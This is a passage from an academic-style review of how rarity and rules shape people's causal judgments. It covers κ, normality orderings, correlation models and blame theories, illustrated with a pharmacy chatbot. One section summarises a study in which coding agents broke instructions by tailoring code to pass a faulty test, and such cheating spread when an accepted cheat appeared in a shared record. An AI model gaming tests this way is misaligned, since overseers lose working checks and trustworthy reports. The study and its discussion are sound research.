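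Two later papers develop this idea. According to *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, rarity affects judgments about human agents by changing what people think the agents know. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, likewise argue that the effect comes from what the person acting unusually knows, not from the unusual act itself. If they are right, the parking study and the pen studies are compatible, because frequency matters in both as evidence about a person, and that evidence can support opposite conclusions.

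Knowledge cannot explain why rarity mattered in the experiments with spinning stars and rolling balls, because those objects know nothing. Sytsma and colleagues limit their claim to agents, so these results do not refute it. The results may mean that rarity works differently for people and for things.

Alternatively, the objects may have broken a prescriptive norm after all. People expect the parts of a designed system to behave regularly. When a part does something it seldom does, it has probably also done something it was not designed to do. A star that spins only half the time, for example, looks faulty. The statistical norm and the norm of proper functioning are therefore hard to separate for artefacts, and an experiment that varies only how often a part does something may also change whether the part seems to be malfunctioning.

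A double six is rare without being a malfunction, so an experiment that asked people to rate the unlikely roll itself would better test whether rarity alone makes something look more like a cause.

### Usual for which model

None of these studies was about AI systems, so applying them to a language model is an inference. The reference-class problem applies directly, because it concerns how anyone counts cases. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is meant to check a dosage table before it answers, and one day it gives a dose without checking. At this pharmacy, it may skip the check in one answer out of 200. The same version of the model may skip it in a third of its answers for other customers, whose system prompts are less strict. Earlier versions may almost never have skipped it, while models from other companies may skip it about half the time.

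The omission is then abnormal for this deployment and for the model's earlier versions, but normal for the current version and for models in general. Each comparison draws attention to a different condition. Someone who counts within the pharmacy will ask what was special about that conversation, while someone who compares versions will look at the update. All the figures can be correct, so checking them more carefully will not settle which comparison to use.

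It is also unclear what would count as an agent-level norm here. A person has one history, but the same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, under different instructions. The "individual" with habits could be the weights, the chatbot as the pharmacy has set it up, or a single long conversation, and a norm that is agent-level on one of these readings is population-level on another.

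The human studies support opposite predictions, depending on whether people see the chatbot as an agent or a component. If they judge it as they judged John, a chatbot that regularly omits the check will look more like the cause than one that omitted it once. If they judge it as a machine part, the single lapse will stand out as a malfunction. If the parking study's result applies here, frequency may matter less for chatbots than for machines in simple stories, because the link between a condition and a chatbot's failure is usually probabilistic.

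### When most of a group cheats

An experiment on AI agents shows how much a rate can change with the reference class. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

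Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of 4 or 16 over three rounds. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Reference class | Agents that cheated |
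|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, in a team with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, in a team with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with an accepted cheat in the record | 0 of 84 |

The first three rows had the same weights. Cheating broke the same written rule in all four, so each cheat was equally abnormal by the prescriptive norm in the instructions. By a statistical norm, a Luna agent that cheated after opening such a record did something rare for the model working alone but almost universal among agents in its position. Its conduct was abnormal compared with that of Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test every time.

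An investigator who compares the agent with the same model working alone will find the agent's conduct unusual and may name it as the cause. If the investigator compares it with other agents that had the same record, the conduct will seem ordinary, and the investigator will look instead at the check that accepted a forbidden solution. Only the second comparison shows that the agent, with the same weights and instructions, would probably have followed the rule if the record had contained no cheat.

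However, the accepted cheat changed more than what was common in the team. Vaid attributes the spread partly to descriptive norms, the tendency to do what others in a group do, and partly to the label, which signalled approval. Approval is closer to a prescriptive norm, and here it conflicted with the written instructions. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when a further line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

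The cheat also gave agents a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then had those cheats in their record cheated too. A statistical norm alone therefore cannot explain the jump from 4% to 94%. The result is also limited in scope, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

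Vaid measured agents' behavior, not people's judgments of what caused the failure. If people judged these agents as participants judged Professor Smith, the 94% would hardly matter, because they would rate an agent that broke the rule as a cause whether or not its teammates had also broken it. This is a guess based on stories about office workers, and people may be more willing to excuse software that was responding to its input.

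A single system can contain several reference classes. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 positions, in which each agent could read the previous code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No code was labelled as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In the networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the overall rate on the first problem reached 30%, which does not represent either the agents next to a cheater or those with only honest neighbours.

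## Combining rarity and rules in one measure of causal strength

An investigator who has chosen a reference class knows how rare a condition was, but not how much its rarity matters compared with a broken rule. In the pharmacy case, whether people will name the common but forbidden edit or the rare but permitted question depends on how they weigh the two. Hitchcock and Knobe proposed a single scale of normality, but it does not specify this weighting. Icard and colleagues later built a formula on the idea of such a scale.

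### One scale from normal to abnormal

*Cause and Norm* illustrates the scale with a philosophy paper that a journal rejects because the reviewer cannot bear to see the word "and" more than three times on a page. The philosophers who wrote it will immediately think about what a more ordinary reviewer would have done, not about what would have happened if the reviewer had written a pop song about their manuscript. An ordinary reviewer uses criteria that are both common and suitable for judging philosophy, and Hitchcock and Knobe think people do not normally separate commonness from suitability. Similarly, someone who calls a person "abnormal" rarely means only that the person is unusual or only that the person falls short of a standard.

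Hitchcock and Knobe give practical reasons for considering both rarity and rules. Common situations are worth imagining because they are likely to recur, as are situations in which people follow the rules, because those are usually the ones we want to bring about. Both reasons are sensible, but they do not show that one scale that combines rarity and rules serves people better than two separate ones.

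Knobe still held this view in January 2026. The abstract of a talk he gave that month, posted on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, describes normality as a mixture of how frequent something is and how good it is. It applies the idea to diseases and innate traits as well as causes.

### What people call normal

Bear and Knobe's *Normality* provides more direct evidence for a mixture. They asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave a "normal" amount.

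| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Computer crashes a month | 4.78 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Minutes a doctor is late for an appointment | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

People thus thought the average person watches more television than is normal. Across the 20 quantities, the average and the ideal both helped predict the normal amount, with the average counting about twice as much.

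For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. For the other six, including the doctor's lateness, it lay outside that range, and three of these six fell outside it again when the researchers repeated the study with more people. Bear and Knobe infer that normality depends on something besides the average and the ideal, and is not simply a weighted combination of the two.

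These answers could reflect a mere correlation, so Bear and Knobe also taught people about an unfamiliar object. Participants saw pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, for one second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. The researchers varied both the average length and the length that earned the best grades. Participants then adjusted a picture until it showed a normal stagnar, and both lengths influenced the result. Other participants, who were asked to produce an average stagnar, did not move it towards the best length, so the grades had not simply distorted people's memory of the average. Since the grades measured how well the tool worked, the ideal here was close to a norm of proper functioning, not a moral norm.

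The weight people gave to the ideal varied by task. It mattered slightly more than the average did when they judged the normal stagnar, but hardly at all when they judged whether an amount of television was "large". The studies support the idea that people have a mixed notion of normality, but none of them asked about causes, so they do not show that causal judgments use this notion, or provide a weighting for a theory of causal judgment.

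### How the measure works

Icard and colleagues assume that people judge a cause by imagining several versions of what happened, partly at random. A factor's sampling propensity is the probability that an imagined version includes it. This propensity is higher for common factors and for factors that conform to the rules. The sampling happens in a person's mind and is unrelated to a language model's token sampling.

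A propensity can therefore differ from the person's beliefs about probabilities. Icard and Knobe describe someone who thinks that the police should respect certain rights of defendants but almost never do. When officers violate those rights, this person may still readily imagine the officers respecting them. Knobe gave a related example in a 2024 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, in which an academic hears a colleague disparage his research and never considers punching the colleague.

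To score a factor, a person would go through these steps many times:

1. Imagine a version of events that includes the factor or leaves it out, according to its sampling propensity.
2. If the factor is present, test sufficiency: let the other conditions vary and see whether the outcome occurs.
3. If the factor is absent, test necessity: keep the other conditions as they really were and see whether the outcome fails to occur.
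4. Score one point if the factor passes the test and none if it fails.

With enough repetitions, the average score approaches a number between 0 and 1 that Icard and colleagues call κ (the Greek letter kappa):

κ(X,Y) = P(X=1) · P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) + P(X=0) · P(Y=0 | do(X=0), Z=z)

- X is the factor and Y is the outcome. Each has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.
- P(X=1) is the factor's sampling propensity, and P(X=0) is one minus that number.
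- The vertical bar means "given that".
- do(X=1) means stepping in to make the factor present, as opposed to merely observing that it is. do(X=0) means removing it.
- Z stands for the other conditions, and Z=z means that they keep the values they actually had.

The factor's sufficiency is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), and its necessity is P(Y=0 | do(X=0), Z=z). The formula weights each by how often people imagine the situation in which they would test it, then adds the two.

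Icard and colleagues hold the other conditions fixed only in the necessity test. Their reason is that people accept a factor as necessary even if it was necessary only because of the particular circumstances, but treat it as sufficient only to the extent that it would still have produced the outcome if circumstances had been slightly different.

The experiments test the scores this procedure produces, but not whether people imagine events this way. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the formula could be kept with another measure of normality in place of the sampling propensity.

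### The pharmacy case in numbers

Suppose people imagine the unreviewed edit with a propensity of 0.60, because engineers at the pharmacy often skip the review, and the odd question with a propensity of 0.10. These invented figures reflect frequency alone. The wrong dose required both the edit and the question.

When an imagined version includes the edit, the chatbot gives the wrong dose only if the version also includes the odd question, so the edit's sufficiency is 0.10. When a version omits the edit, the question stays as it was and the chatbot gives the right dose, so the edit's necessity is 1. By the same reasoning, the question has a sufficiency of 0.60 and a necessity of 1.

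- Edit: κ = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.46
- Question: κ = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.96

If only frequency counts, the customer's question is a much stronger cause than the edit. Now suppose the review rule also counts, and it makes people imagine the engineer obtaining the review so readily that the edit's propensity falls to 0.05.

- Edit: κ = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.955
- Question: κ = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.905

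The ranking flips, and the edit becomes the stronger cause. The flip comes when the two propensities are equal:

| Propensity of the edit | κ of the edit | κ of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.905 |

This holds for any two factors that are both necessary for an outcome. If the edit's propensity is p and the question's is q, then κ is pq + 1 − p for the edit and pq + 1 − q for the question. The first minus the second is q − p, so the factor with the lower propensity always has the higher κ, by the difference between the propensities.

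The formula also explains why people ignore conditions that are always present. The model's weights are in every imagined version, so their propensity is 1 and nobody tests their necessity. Their κ is the probability that both other factors are present, which is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 before taking the rule into account. But an irrelevant fixture such as the pharmacy's logo would also get 0.06, since the chatbot gives the wrong dose in 6% of imagined versions whatever the logo looks like. The formula in this form is therefore useful only for grading factors already shown to have made a difference.

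It also predicts supersession, though very little in this case. When the rule lowers the edit's propensity, the question's score falls only from 0.96 to 0.905. The fall equals the question's propensity multiplied by the drop in the edit's, so it is small when the factor is rare. The score for Suzy's expected arrival in the motion-detector story would fall far more. If the formula is right, learning that an engineer skipped a review should do little to make an unusual question seem like less of a cause.

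Icard and colleagues assume that breaking a rule lowers a factor's propensity, but they don't specify by how much. In the pharmacy case, if the rule lowers the edit's propensity from 0.60 to 0.30, the question is still the stronger cause. The edit becomes the stronger cause only if the rule lowers its propensity below 0.10.

In Roxborough and Cumby's variant of the pen story, participants named the professor, whose act was common but forbidden, over the assistant, whose act was rare but allowed. For κ to produce that result, the rule must have made a common act harder to imagine than a rare one. If rules generally have that strong an effect, people will name the unreviewed edit. But Sytsma and colleagues found that the habits of a group had no effect on judgments about people, so participants may have named the professor without the rule having to outweigh the rarity of the assistant's act.

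### When either condition is enough

Suppose instead that either the edit or the question alone could have produced the wrong dose. Removing one changes nothing, so its necessity is 0, and its presence guarantees the outcome, so its sufficiency is 1. κ then equals the factor's propensity. On frequency alone, κ is 0.60 for the edit and 0.10 for the question, so the more normal factor is the stronger cause. Counting the review rule lowers the edit's κ to 0.05, so breaking the rule makes the edit less of a cause.

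Icard and colleagues call this reversal abnormal deflation. They had devised κ to fit three known effects: the higher rating for abnormal factors, supersession, and the absence of supersession when either factor alone is enough. The reversal was a new prediction, so it was a better test of κ.

Two experiments used four stories each. In the first, Billy either followed a rule or broke it, for example by ignoring a signal or stealing from a friend. In the second, the factor being judged was either likely or unlikely. The first experiment had 426 participants and the second had 370, after excluding people who failed questions about the story. Nearly a quarter failed in the second experiment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the factor caused the outcome.

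| Kind of norm | Structure | Rating when abnormal | Rating when normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | Both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | Either factor enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The prediction held for both kinds of norm, although the reversal for rules was less than half the size of the usual effect. The result is hard to explain by blame, because people rated the rule-breaker as less of a cause. It also fits the choices of the adults who watched the music box, most of whom chose the more expected star when either star was enough.

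The second experiment tested rarity more directly than the earlier game with the coin and dice, because participants rated the likely or unlikely factor itself. One of the four stories involved dice. When the outcome needed both factors, participants rated the factor higher if it was unlikely, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

Older measures of causal strength do not produce this pattern. One common measure subtracts the outcome's probability without the factor from its probability with the factor. When the outcome needs both factors, this difference equals the probability of the other factor, so the measure cannot explain why a factor's own rarity affects its rating.

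κ fails elsewhere, however. In Sytsma and colleagues' story about John, the habitual pen-taker, the professor's act was abnormal by his own habits and by the rule, while John's was normal by both. The shortage required both acts, so κ should be higher for the professor, but participants gave John the much higher rating. His habit may have made him seem careless, and κ has no term for carelessness.

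### A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked

κ turns normality into a number, so it can compare any two conditions. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock, uses an ordering instead. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that state how they depend on each other. A "world" is one assignment of values to the variables, such as "unreviewed edit, ordinary question, right dose". The analyst then judges which worlds are at least as normal as which others.

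The ordering must be a partial preorder, which means it satisfies two conditions. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if one world is at least as normal as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as normal as the third. The analyst can leave a pair of worlds unranked, which means declining to compare them rather than calling them equally normal. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), a companion paper, points out that several other formal treatments of normality in effect require a complete ranking.

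To show that a factor was a cause, the analyst has to find a world that is at least as normal as what really happened and in which changing the factor changes the outcome. Such a world is called a witness. As *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarises the approach, a cause is stronger the more normal its best witness is.

This restriction removes some odd verdicts. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it, and the man drinks it and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival. But the equations have the same form as those for a fire that either lightning or a match could have started, where both count as causes. The man's survival depends on the antidote only if the coffee is poisoned, so the witness would have to be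 a world with poison and no antidote. That world is more normal than the actual one because it lacks the antidote, but less normal because it contains the poison. The two worlds are therefore unranked, so the imagined one cannot be a witness and the antidote does not count as a cause.

In the pharmacy case, the edit's witness is a world in which the engineer gets the review and the customer still asks the odd question. The question's witness is a world in which the customer asks an ordinary question and the engineer still skips the review. If the analyst judges the edit by the rule and the question by frequency, each witness is more normal than what happened, so both factors are causes. But the first witness is more normal by the rule, and the second by frequency. Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines leave such a pair unranked unless there is a special reason to rank it, so neither factor is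 the stronger cause.

An analyst who has no good way to weigh a rule against a frequency can therefore say so instead of inventing a propensity. However, the ordering does not fully describe what people do, since participants in Roxborough and Cumby's study favoured one candidate when the two norms conflicted.

### A rival based on correlation

In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas keep the idea that people imagine alternatives but replace the tests of necessity and sufficiency. They propose that people call a factor the cause if it is highly correlated with the outcome across the imagined alternatives.

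Quillien and Lucas also propose that people imagine alternatives that stay close to what really happened. For each factor, people keep its real value with probability s, and otherwise imagine a value according to its usual chance. They estimated s at 0.73 from their experiments, so a factor that had a 10% chance of occurring and did occur would appear in about 76% of the imagined alternatives (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.757).

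For the pharmacy, with chances of 0.60 and 0.10, the correlation with the wrong dose is about 0.50 for the edit and 0.82 for the question. κ gave the same order on frequency alone. The two theories agree on the order of any two such factors, and when Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine earlier studies, both theories fitted the data reasonably well. One set of results favoured the correlation. When either of two factors was enough to cause the outcome, people rated a factor higher if the other was unlikely, whereas under κ the other factor makes no difference.

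To separate the theories, Quillien and Lucas used games with more than two factors. In the first, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. When no draw is necessary, κ is higher for the likely draws. Winning is more closely correlated with the unlikely draws, because a player who gets both likely coloured balls still needs an unlikely one. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35 on a scale from 1 to 9.

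A second game had three urns of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls, and a player needed two coloured balls to win. In one version the player drew a coloured ball from every urn, and in the other from every urn except the one with 19. The table shows the average ratings alongside both measures, with κ calculated from the unadjusted probabilities and the correlation calculated with s = 0.73.

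| What the player drew | Draw that participants rated | κ | Correlation | Average rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured balls | Hard urn (1 in 20) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 5.52 |
| Three coloured balls | Middle urn (10 in 20) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 6.52 |
| Three coloured balls | Easy urn (19 in 20) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 5.12 |
| Two, missing at the easy urn | Hard urn (1 in 20) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
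| Two, missing at the easy urn | Middle urn (10 in 20) | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.36 |

κ gets the order right when the player missed at the easy urn but wrong when all three draws succeeded. The correlation gets both right. In the first version, a player will probably succeed at the easy urn and fail at the hard one, so the middle urn usually decides the game. In the second, people who stay close to what happened imagine the player missing at the easy urn. The player then needs both of the other balls, and the hard urn becomes the main obstacle.

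Quillien and Lucas report that scores from a slightly different version of κ correlated with the average ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.99 for their own model. Both figures are based on only five averages, so the order of the ratings is better evidence than the closeness of the fit. The games also contain no rules to break, so they show how people treat likely and unlikely factors but not how much a rule should count. This theory therefore needs a weight for rules, just as κ does.

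The difference between the theories matters for systems with several safeguards. Suppose a wrong dose reaches a pharmacy's customer only if at least two of three checks miss it. One check misses one error in 20, another misses half and the third misses 19 in 20. If all three miss an error, κ is slightly higher for the nearly useless third check than for either of the others. If people judge checks as they judged urns, they will name the check that misses half as the cause.

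### Choosing the ranking to get a verdict

All of these approaches need a judgment about what was normal, and an analyst could make that judgment to get the conclusion they want. In the pharmacy case, an analyst who wants to name the engineer can set the edit's propensity at 0.05, and one who prefers to name the customer can set it at 0.30, even if they agree on everything the chatbot and the people did. An analyst can also choose the reference class, which matters because skipping reviews may be common at this company and rare elsewhere.

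McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* describes the general problem that the same event can violate one set of norms and conform to another that applies just as well. If norms help determine what is a cause, an analyst must either select the relevant set, which brings in people's interests and purposes, or accept that something is a cause only relative to a set of norms. In both cases, what caused an event no longer depends only on the world.

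Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept much of this in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. They write that adding normality makes the problem of justifying a causal model "even more acute", because normality can stand for moral duties, conventions, statistics or what is typical of a kind of thing. They think the choice of variables already makes causal judgments partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the road's design, a sociologist the pub beside it and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and each answer is reasonable.

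Their main reply is that the ranking does not change the causal model. The model represents what would happen if someone changed a variable, and *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* calls it the "objective core" of causation. An engineer can rerun the chatbot without the edit, and its answers will not depend on anyone's opinion about review policies. The ranking can therefore select only among conditions that made a difference. This limits what an analyst can claim, but it does not help to choose between the edit and the question, because both made a difference.

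Halpern and Hitchcock also argue that people can defend and criticise a ranking with reasons. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to justify her view of what was normal. In the pharmacy case, one side could cite the written policy and the other could reply that managers had never enforced it. The outcome may still be disputed, but neither side can choose a number arbitrarily.

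McDonald answers that causal relations always hold relative to a set of alternatives. The professor's taking a pen caused the shortage relative to his taking none, and the assistant's taking a pen caused it relative to the assistant's taking none. Both relations exist whatever anyone thinks, and norms only draw our attention to one of them. This seems the best of the replies, because it explains how two analysts can name different causes without either being wrong about the facts. But it implies that the claim "the edit caused the overdose advice" is incomplete until someone specifies the alternative.

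The objection is less serious for psychologists, because a sampling propensity is supposed to be a fact about people that researchers can discover. κ also rules out some results whatever the propensities are. For example, if breaking a rule lowers a factor's propensity, it can never raise the factor's score when either factor alone is enough for the outcome. Researchers do risk inferring the propensities from the same ratings that the propensities are meant to explain. To guard against this, they could ask people beforehand how events could have gone differently, and count how often they mention each alternative. Icard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people more often mentioned alternatives that were common or good. The same method could measure how far a rule like the pharmacy's lowers a propensity.

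## Whether the effect concerns causes or blame

Theories such as κ assume that a broken rule changes which alternatives people imagine. But a broken rule might instead change whom people want to blame, or what they take the word "caused" to mean, in which case people who say "the engineer caused it" would be making a moral judgment.

Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a case from their earlier work. Mark is rollerblading behind Lauren on a footpath. A cat jumps out of the bushes, Lauren steps into his path, and they collide. Most people name the cat as the cause. When the story adds a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, most people name Mark. The collision is the same in both versions, so the rule must have changed how readers judged it.

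### The wish to blame

According to the theory of culpable control, which the psychologist Mark Alicke developed in papers of 1992 and 2000, the change is a mistake. On this theory, the ordinary concept of a cause is purely descriptive, so a rule has no bearing on how much an action contributed to a harm. Ideally, people would work out what someone did and intended before deciding how much to blame them. Alicke thinks people often start by disliking the person who broke the rule and wanting to blame them, then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame.

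In Alicke's 1992 experiment, a driver speeds home and hits another car. He is hurrying to hide something from his parents, either an anniversary present for them or a vial of cocaine. Participants rated the driver as more of a cause of the collision when he was hiding cocaine. He broke the same speed limit in both versions, and his motive didn't affect the collision, so the difference seems to come from participants' dislike of him.

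Sytsma later repeated the study and found that readers also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. A bad driver is more likely to crash, so readers may have made a reasonable inference about his driving rather than letting their dislike distort their judgment.

Culpable control also fits poorly with abnormal deflation, in which people give a rule-breaker a lower causal rating when either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome. It also fits poorly with the drug vignette, because the patient recovers. Alicke allows that people also exaggerate the role of those they want to praise, but they are unlikely to praise a doctor who ignored hospital policy more than a pharmacist who followed it.

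### A concept with responsibility built in

Sytsma and colleagues agree with Alicke that moral evaluation affects causal ratings but deny that this is a mistake. On their responsibility view, the ordinary concept of a cause is partly normative, because calling someone the cause is close to calling that person responsible. Someone who breaks a relevant rule is usually more responsible, so people who give Mark a higher rating are using the word "cause" correctly.

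The two theories make the same prediction about most stories but differ over features that should not affect responsibility, such as a person's gender or general character. If people are biased, anything that makes them want to blame Mark can raise his causal rating. If they are competently applying a concept of responsibility, such a feature should matter only when it supports a reasonable inference about something relevant, as the cocaine did about the man's driving. Sytsma also holds that a broken rule must be connected to the outcome. When the stories in a 2019 study stated what the person knew and wanted, Sytsma found that the rule itself had only a marginal further effect, which suggests that rules matter largely because readers infer a guilty state of mind from them.

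### Rules with no bearing on the harm

In *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms*, Güver and Kneer (2023) tested the two theories with rules unconnected to the harm. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,162 participants in total after exclusions.

The first used a story based on a real accident. Lauren, who runs the stage effects at a music festival, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, catches fire and injures several people. The researchers wrote four versions:

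- **No rule:** the story doesn't mention whether people may smoke.
- **Relevant rule:** the festival bans smoking.
- **Irrelevant rule:** the festival bans going topless, and Mark wears only his underwear.
- **Silly rule:** the festival asks everyone to wear a green cap to set a world record. Mark agrees but then decides not to, and the attempt fails.

Each of the 195 participants read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Mark caused the injuries. All three rules raised the rating, although a shirt or a green cap would not have kept the powder from catching fire. Participants also blamed Mark more and thought he deserved more punishment, but they were not reliably more likely to think he had known about the injuries or wanted them.

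In the second experiment, 287 people read the version without a rule alongside one of the other three, and rated both men. The irrelevant and silly rules no longer made a reliable difference to the ratings. Güver and Kneer infer that people themselves do not think such rules should count, and that the effect in the first experiment was therefore a bias.

The third experiment tested whether a rule-breaker seems careless because the accident seems easier to foresee. In the story, Mark fires a gun at an outdoor shooting range. A wild boar frightens Lauren, a hiker, who tumbles down a hill into the path of the bullet. In the three versions with a rule, Mark breaks it by shooting while the range is closed, shooting without the required gloves and glasses, or sneaking in crisps and a soft drink. People tend to overrate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, so some of the 680 participants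 judged how foreseeable an injury was before they learned of it. The table's last two columns give their results. All figures are differences from the version without a rule, in standard deviations.

| Rule that Mark broke | Festival: causal rating, one version per reader | Festival: causal rating, two versions side by side | Shooting range: causal rating | Shooting range: foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
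| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Irrelevant | 0.63 | No reliable difference | 0.81 | No reliable difference |
| Silly | 0.45 | No reliable difference | 0.57 | No reliable difference |

Foreseeability therefore cannot explain why the gloves or the crisps mattered, and it probably explains only part of the effect of the closed range. Participants who already knew about the injury found it more foreseeable when Mark had broken an irrelevant or silly rule. If a study had asked about foreseeability only after participants learned of the injury, the higher causal ratings would have looked more reasonable than they were.

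Some of the rules are more relevant than they seem. When Mark refused the cap, he broke his word and helped spoil a record attempt, which gives readers a separate reason to think badly of him. The shooting range banned shooting without gloves and glasses, so on a strict reading Mark should not have been shooting at all, and the injury depended on his shooting. The rule against going topless has neither problem.

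The 2025 paper repeated the festival result with a story about rubbish bags that catch fire outside a block of flats. The irrelevant rule required blue bags, and Mark used grey ones that were otherwise identical. Breaking the rule raised his causal rating by 1.08 standard deviations when each person read one version, and by 0.40 when people compared two versions. About three quarters of those who compared them gave both men the same rating, so the 0.40 difference came from a minority. *The good, the bad, and the timely* describes a related result for two people who perform the same action one after the other. Readers tend to name the later person as the cause, but this preference nearly disappeared when only the earlier person had broken a rule, even though the rule had nothing to do with the effect.

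These results are a serious problem for the responsibility view. Its defenders could say that anything that makes someone seem more responsible may properly affect causal judgments, but most participants disregarded the irrelevant rules when they compared the stories. However, seeing the stories side by side makes it obvious what the researchers are testing, so some participants may have given equal ratings to seem consistent. Legal doctrine disregards breaches that have no bearing on the harm, but Güver and Kneer point out that lay juries decide causation in Britain and the United States, and such a breach could sway them.

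The effect of the relevant rule is harder for Alicke's theory to explain, because it was still considerable in the side-by-side comparison. About two thirds of participants gave the man who smoked against the rules a different causal rating from the man who broke no rule. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases survive reflection, just as people's choices still differ when the same risk is described in lives saved or lives lost. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because an effect can then be called a bias whether or not it survives reflection.

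Güver and Kneer also found that, once they took blame ratings into account, none of the three kinds of rule had a significant further effect on causal ratings in the festival and rubbish-bag stories. One would expect this if blame raises causal ratings. But the same pattern could arise if causal judgments affect blame, since people who think Mark contributed more will also blame him more.

### Two ways to hear the question

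Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, propose an accountability hypothesis, according to which people can understand "Did Mark cause the accident?" as a question about how Mark's action contributed to the accident or about whether Mark should answer for it. People who understand it in the second sense will name the rule-breaker without having any unusual view of what led to what. Unlike the responsibility view, this hypothesis leaves "cause" with a purely descriptive sense, which a clearer question can bring out.

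In their best-known test, Tom employs two gardeners, Alex and Benni, who each tend a third of the plants alone and share the last third. Both have always used two fertilisers, A and B. Tom reads that mixing fertilisers can damage plants and decides that both men should use only A. Alex uses A, Benni uses B, and the plants they share dry up. Participants named Benni as the cause more readily than Alex. When the question was about the two chemicals, however, they showed no such preference, although B was the forbidden one. A chemical cannot be accountable for anything, so participants had no reason to interpret the question as a moral one.

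The researchers also varied what Benni knew and intended. In different versions, he uses fertiliser B on purpose, picks it up by accident, never hears about Tom's decision, or hears a lie from Alex, who wants to get him into trouble. These differences affected people's causal answers, even though they don't change what the fertiliser does to a plant. This is what we would expect if people are judging accountability.

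The garden also tests culpable control. If people exaggerate a rule-breaker's contribution, they should overestimate how much damage that person's fertiliser does. Samland and Waldmann therefore asked participants what share of the flowers would dry up with A alone, with B alone and with both. They conclude that their five experiments favour accountability over both culpable control and the idea that a broken rule makes people imagine alternatives.

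The festival study raises a difficulty for this view. Participants answered the same causal question about two men, on scales printed one below the other, and about two thirds rated the man who broke the smoking ban differently from the man who broke no rule. Güver and Kneer find it hard to see why anyone would read the question in a moral sense for one man and a descriptive sense for the other. But readers who took it in a moral sense for both men would also give different ratings, because only one man had broken a rule. The objection therefore works only if readers took the question about the man who broke no rule in a descriptive sense.

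### Which alternatives come to mind

The garden case seems to refute the counterfactual-relevance view, which holds that a broken rule, like a rare event, leads people to imagine the normal alternative. If Benni had obeyed Tom, the plants would not have had fertiliser B on them, so on this view the broken rule should raise the ratings of both Benni and the chemical.

Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, replied that people may imagine alternatives to only part of what happened. For example, they can think about what Benni could have done differently without considering how the fertiliser could have been different. To test this, they repeated the garden experiment with 610 people, 439 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Before naming a cause, participants said whether it was relevant to consider alternatives to what the men did, to the two applications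 of fertiliser, or to the chemicals.

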